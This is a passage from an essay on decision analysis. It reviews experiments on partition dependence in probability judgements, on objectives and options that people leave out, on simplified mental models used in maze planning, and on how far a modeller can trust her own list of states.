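Suppose the woman at the bus stop thinks light and heavy traffic are equally likely, and her w is 0.5. With two columns, she gives light traffic 0.5, and the bus scores 1.5. She then splits heavy traffic into six kinds, such as roadworks and accidents. Light traffic is now one of seven states, so she gives it 0.5/7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.32. The bus now scores 0.96, so she walks. Jeffrey's proof that splitting a state changes nothing assumes that the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole, and hers no longer do.

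In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this bias for separate events and for continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it even when people could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. People who distrust their exact figures therefore can't rely on a range to avoid the bias.

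Equal shares can't explain all of the fault-tree result, at least on this simple formula. Students who saw the full tree gave vandalism 5.1 percent. The formula gives each of the seven branches at least w/7, so w was at most about 0.36. The equal-share part of the formula gives "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the first short tree a total of 4w/7 in the full tree, but only w/4 in the short tree. The difference is 0.32w, which is at most 11.5 percentage points. The shortfall was 46.8 − 14.0 = 32.8 points, so roughly two-thirds of it must have another cause, such as forgetting the ignition. Fox and Clemen argue the converse, that the older explanations of the fault-tree result can't fully account for the effect of dividing the list.

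Ahn and Ergin's model, in which an event can have less weight than the sum of its parts, can describe both effects. In the full tree, the battery, fuel system and other engine faults got 26.4, 19.3 and 7.6 percent, and "all other problems" got 7.8 percent. If the first three figures stay as the weights in the first short tree, "all other problems" would need a weight of about 8.7 to receive 14.0 percent there. Its weight would then have risen by about 1, although it had taken over three branches that together got 39.0 percent in the full tree.

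With these weights, the model implies shares of 42.6, 31.1 and 12.3 percent for the three named branches in the first short tree. The students gave them 43.2, 30.9 and 11.6. The model fits the other short tree less well. It implies 38.7 percent for the starting system and 28.5 for the ignition, while students gave 35.7 and 34.3. Ahn and Ergin suggest reading their model as being about unforeseen contingencies, and the first short tree fits that reading well, because the students divided the failures almost as if the missing branches didn't exist.

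### A larger test

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman recently repeated most of a set of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The original experiments used groups of between 20 and 74 students. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online and asked each of them every question.

The experiments change the wording of a question without changing the event. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. If people lean towards giving each possibility the same probability, their answers should shift towards 50 percent with the first wording and towards 14 percent with the second.

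| Question | Equal shares under the two wordings (%) | Average answers (%) | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 50 and 14 | 31.9 and 26.7 | 0.15 |
| Sports, one possibility of seven | 50 and 14 | 27.7 and 25.1 | 0.08 |
| Which of 30 shares will rise most | 50 and 3 | 19.8 and 18.0 | 0.04 |
| Weather, five days of seven | 50 and 71 | 56.8 and 66.9 | 0.47 |
| Whether an applicant gets a job, one possibility of ten | 50 and 10 | 59.9 and 47.5 | 0.31 |

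The last column divides the gap between the average answers by the gap between the equal shares. The calculation is based on the assumption that everybody divided up the possibilities as the wording suggested. If some people didn't, it may understate the weight for those who did.

All five differences are in the expected direction, but the one for shares is too small to distinguish from chance, and the one for sports is significant on only one of the two main statistical tests. Most of the effects are smaller than in 2003. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, accepts Ding and Feldman's verdict that the replication was successful, with weaker effects. Their verdict depends partly on a rule they settled after seeing the data, to count the first three questions as one success if two of them worked.

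The job question is the most relevant to a real decision, because people had read part of a letter recommending the applicant. Even with this evidence, their answers shifted 12 points depending on the wording.

*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models an expert's answer as a weighted average of her real probability, an equal share for each category, and anchors left over from her answers to earlier questions. An analyst who knew the weights could remove the bias by working backwards to the real probability. But the implied weights in the table run from 0.04 to 0.47 among people from the same sample, so an analyst would have to estimate them separately for each kind of question. Earlier questions may matter too. People who answered the question about shares first averaged 21.9 percent under one wording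 and 13.9 percent under the other, while people who had already answered something else showed no difference. However, only about a fifth of the sample answered that question first, and one of the two tests for that group did not meet the stricter threshold Ding and Feldman had set.

The 2003 experiments also let people choose between $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's share price rose the most of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. Someone who gave "yes" and "no" equal probability would value the bet at $25, and someone who gave each of the 30 companies equal probability would value it at about $1.67. In those experiments, 23 percent took the bet under the first wording and 11 percent under the second. Ding and Feldman found 21.0 and 23.8 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. They didn't pay anyone according to the choice, whereas the original experimenters did for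 some participants, so this isn't a perfect test. One reviewer whose comments appear with Espinosa's summary thought the result might mean that choices behave differently from stated probabilities.

If that is right, the bias is mainly a problem for people who fill in tables. A wording that would change the probabilities people write down may not affect them when they choose directly, as Jones could with his uncle's promise.

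### Aims and options that people leave out

A decision maker also needs to know what she wants. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people, such as business students choosing an internship, to write down their objectives for an important decision of their own. The participants then marked every objective that mattered to them on a longer list. In three studies, nearly half of the objectives they marked were missing from what they had first written. They rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had written down. Bond and colleagues found the same pattern among people making a real decision at a technology company.

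Part of this may be because people readily tick an objective such as "friendly colleagues" once somebody suggests it. The importance ratings make that less likely to be the full explanation, but people may also rate suggested objectives too highly. The studies also didn't establish how often the missing objectives would have changed the choice.

Suppose a person compares two internships using a list that covers half of what matters to her. The listed and unlisted aims are equally important, and how the internships compare on one half tells her nothing about how they compare on the other. Half the time, the internships differ more on the listed aims, so her choice is right. In the other cases, they differ more on the unlisted aims, and her choice is right in half of those. By this rough calculation, she picks the better internship three times in four, compared with two in four for a coin toss.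 She will do better than this if good internships tend to be good in most respects.

Leaving out an aim coarsens the model. The internship's cell in the table covers both friendly and unfriendly offices, and its number is wrong because she hasn't averaged over the two. Bond and colleagues tried several remedies in a 2010 follow-up. People listed more objectives when the researchers named broad categories, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to find more.

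Objectives can in turn help people think of options. Johannes Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people who used their objectives as prompts came up with more and better alternatives than people who didn't. Asking "what would get me there on time?" might well have brought the taxi to mind. Such a prompt helps when the person knows about the option but hasn't thought of it. It seems less likely to help someone who has never heard of the option, or who has already dismissed it as impossible for her.

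People's choices can also depend on how someone else has grouped the options. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment in which people choosing sweets from three bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls. One attempt to repeat it, with children and adults, found no effect, but a later one succeeded. In another study they describe, people selecting from a set of job applicants had every applicant in front of them, yet they chose a group that was more varied on whichever criterion the researchers had used to divide the applicants, whether gender, nationality or university. Experienced personnel managers did the same.

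### Planning through a maze

The most encouraging results come from tasks where everything relevant is on the screen. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, had people guide a dot through mazes on a small grid with several obstacles. Their theory is that people plan with a reduced version of the maze that contains only some of the obstacles. They value a reduced version by

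value = U(plan made with it) − cost × (number of obstacles in it),

where U is how well the plan works in the real maze, including the obstacles that the planner ignored.

Suppose a person loses one point for each step they take and one for each obstacle they keep in mind. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, B blocks the obvious way around A, and C is in a far corner.

| Obstacles kept in mind | Steps to the goal | Value |
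|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | −16 |
| A | 13 | −14 |
| A and B | 10 | −12 |
| A, B and C | 10 | −13 |

The best version includes obstacles A and B. It leaves out C because considering C takes effort and doesn't shorten the route. A person who kept only the obstacles on the direct path would miss B. Decision analysts follow the same rule when they add detail to a model for as long as it is worth the effort, but here the rule applies to a few seconds of thought.

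Ho and colleagues tested which obstacles people had used by highlighting each one after the maze and asking how aware of it the person had been. The ratings were higher for obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. People might have noticed an obstacle only while steering around it, so in another version the obstacles disappeared once the person began to move. Other versions tested memory for where the obstacles had been, or hid each one until the person moved the mouse over it, which recorded what people looked at without relying on their reports. The theory also predicted these measures.

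A 2025 study by Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming, *How Attention Simplifies Mental Representations for Planning*, qualifies this. They found that people's awareness of an obstacle also depended on what was near it, and that people simplified a maze more successfully when the relevant obstacles were on the same side. The strength of this effect varied a good deal from person to person. Someone who shows it may keep an irrelevant obstacle because it is beside a relevant one, and leave out a relevant obstacle that stands alone.

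Ho's formula has the same difficulty as Savage's test, because calculating how well a plan works in the real maze requires knowing the real maze. The theory predicts which simplification people will reach, but doesn't explain how they reach it without first working through everything they end up ignoring. A glance may be enough for a small grid, since a person can see roughly where the obstacles are before deciding which ones to think about, but the woman at the bus stop can't find out about a strike that way.

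People do so well with mazes and so badly with fault trees probably because they can see what they discard from a maze, but had to recall what was missing from the short tree. Bond's students also had to list their objectives from memory, and they easily recognised the missing ones when they saw them.

### Can a modeller trust her own list?

Savage noted that people largely agree in practice about which small world to use, but their agreement is weak evidence that they have chosen well. People who looked at the same short fault tree made the same mistake, so they could have agreed closely while all overlooking the ignition. But the experiments don't test Savage's formal condition for a microcosm, so they can't settle whether he was right to call the danger of a misleading pseudo-microcosm "remote".

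His reply to Barnard, that "something else" completes any list and usually has a very small probability, is more open to challenge. The students had such a branch and gave it 14 percent, when their fellow students' judgements implied 46.8 percent. If the woman at the bus stop had added "something else" to her table and underestimated it by the same proportion, she would have given it a probability of about 0.06 instead of 0.2. The bus would have scored 1.23, and she would still have taken it. The column helps only if she bases its probability on something other than how likely it feels, such as a record of how often her journeys have gone wrong in ways she didn't foresee.

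She might try to give the unknown enough weight by splitting it, perhaps into "something goes wrong with the bus" and "something goes wrong with the road". Fischhoff's results suggest that this would raise the total probability she gives it. But the unknown would then fill two of the table's four columns, and a tendency towards equal shares would pull its total towards one-half whether the real figure was 0.2 or 0.002. She could end up overestimating it by as much as she had underestimated it before.

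Cost-and-benefit refinement has a related weakness, because it relies on the analyst's intuitions about what more thought would reveal. If a tree looks complete with half of its causes gone, the analyst will think there is little left to find, and when she applies the formula she will stop. The mechanic who puts the chance of an unlisted fault at 14 percent underestimates what the list leaves out, even though his arithmetic is correct. Phillips's rule of stopping when people no longer feel uneasy has the same problem.

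Feeling sure is generally a poor guide to being right. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave odds of 100 to 1 or more that they were right about which of two causes of death was more common, they were wrong about one time in eight. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. These were errors about quantities rather than omissions, but a modeller relies on the same feeling of certainty when she decides that her table is finished.

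The results support some easy precautions. A modeller can write her own list before she looks at anyone else's, look for more objectives after she thinks she has finished, and use those objectives to find options. She can also divide the states in two different ways and check whether her probabilities are consistent.

None of these studies followed people through a real decision to see whether those with larger models ended up better off. The fault-tree studies measured probabilities, Bond and colleagues counted objectives, and Siebert and Keeney assessed alternatives. A longer list could make decisions worse, by taking up time or by adding far-fetched states that people then give an equal share of the probability.

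The obvious experiment would randomly assign people to choose, say, a health insurance plan using either a small model or an enlarged one, then compare their results a year later. It would have to be large. If the enlarged model changed one choice in ten, and each change improved the outcome by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much outcomes vary between people), the average improvement would be only a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,600 people in each group.

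A more efficient design would have everyone choose twice, first with the small model and then with the enlarged one. When the two choices differed, a coin toss would decide which one the person carried out. The researchers would need to follow only the people whose choices differed. On the same assumptions, about 32 of them would be enough, which means recruiting about 320 people. Participants would have to accept the coin toss, so the design would suit a choice between phone contracts better than one between cancer treatments.
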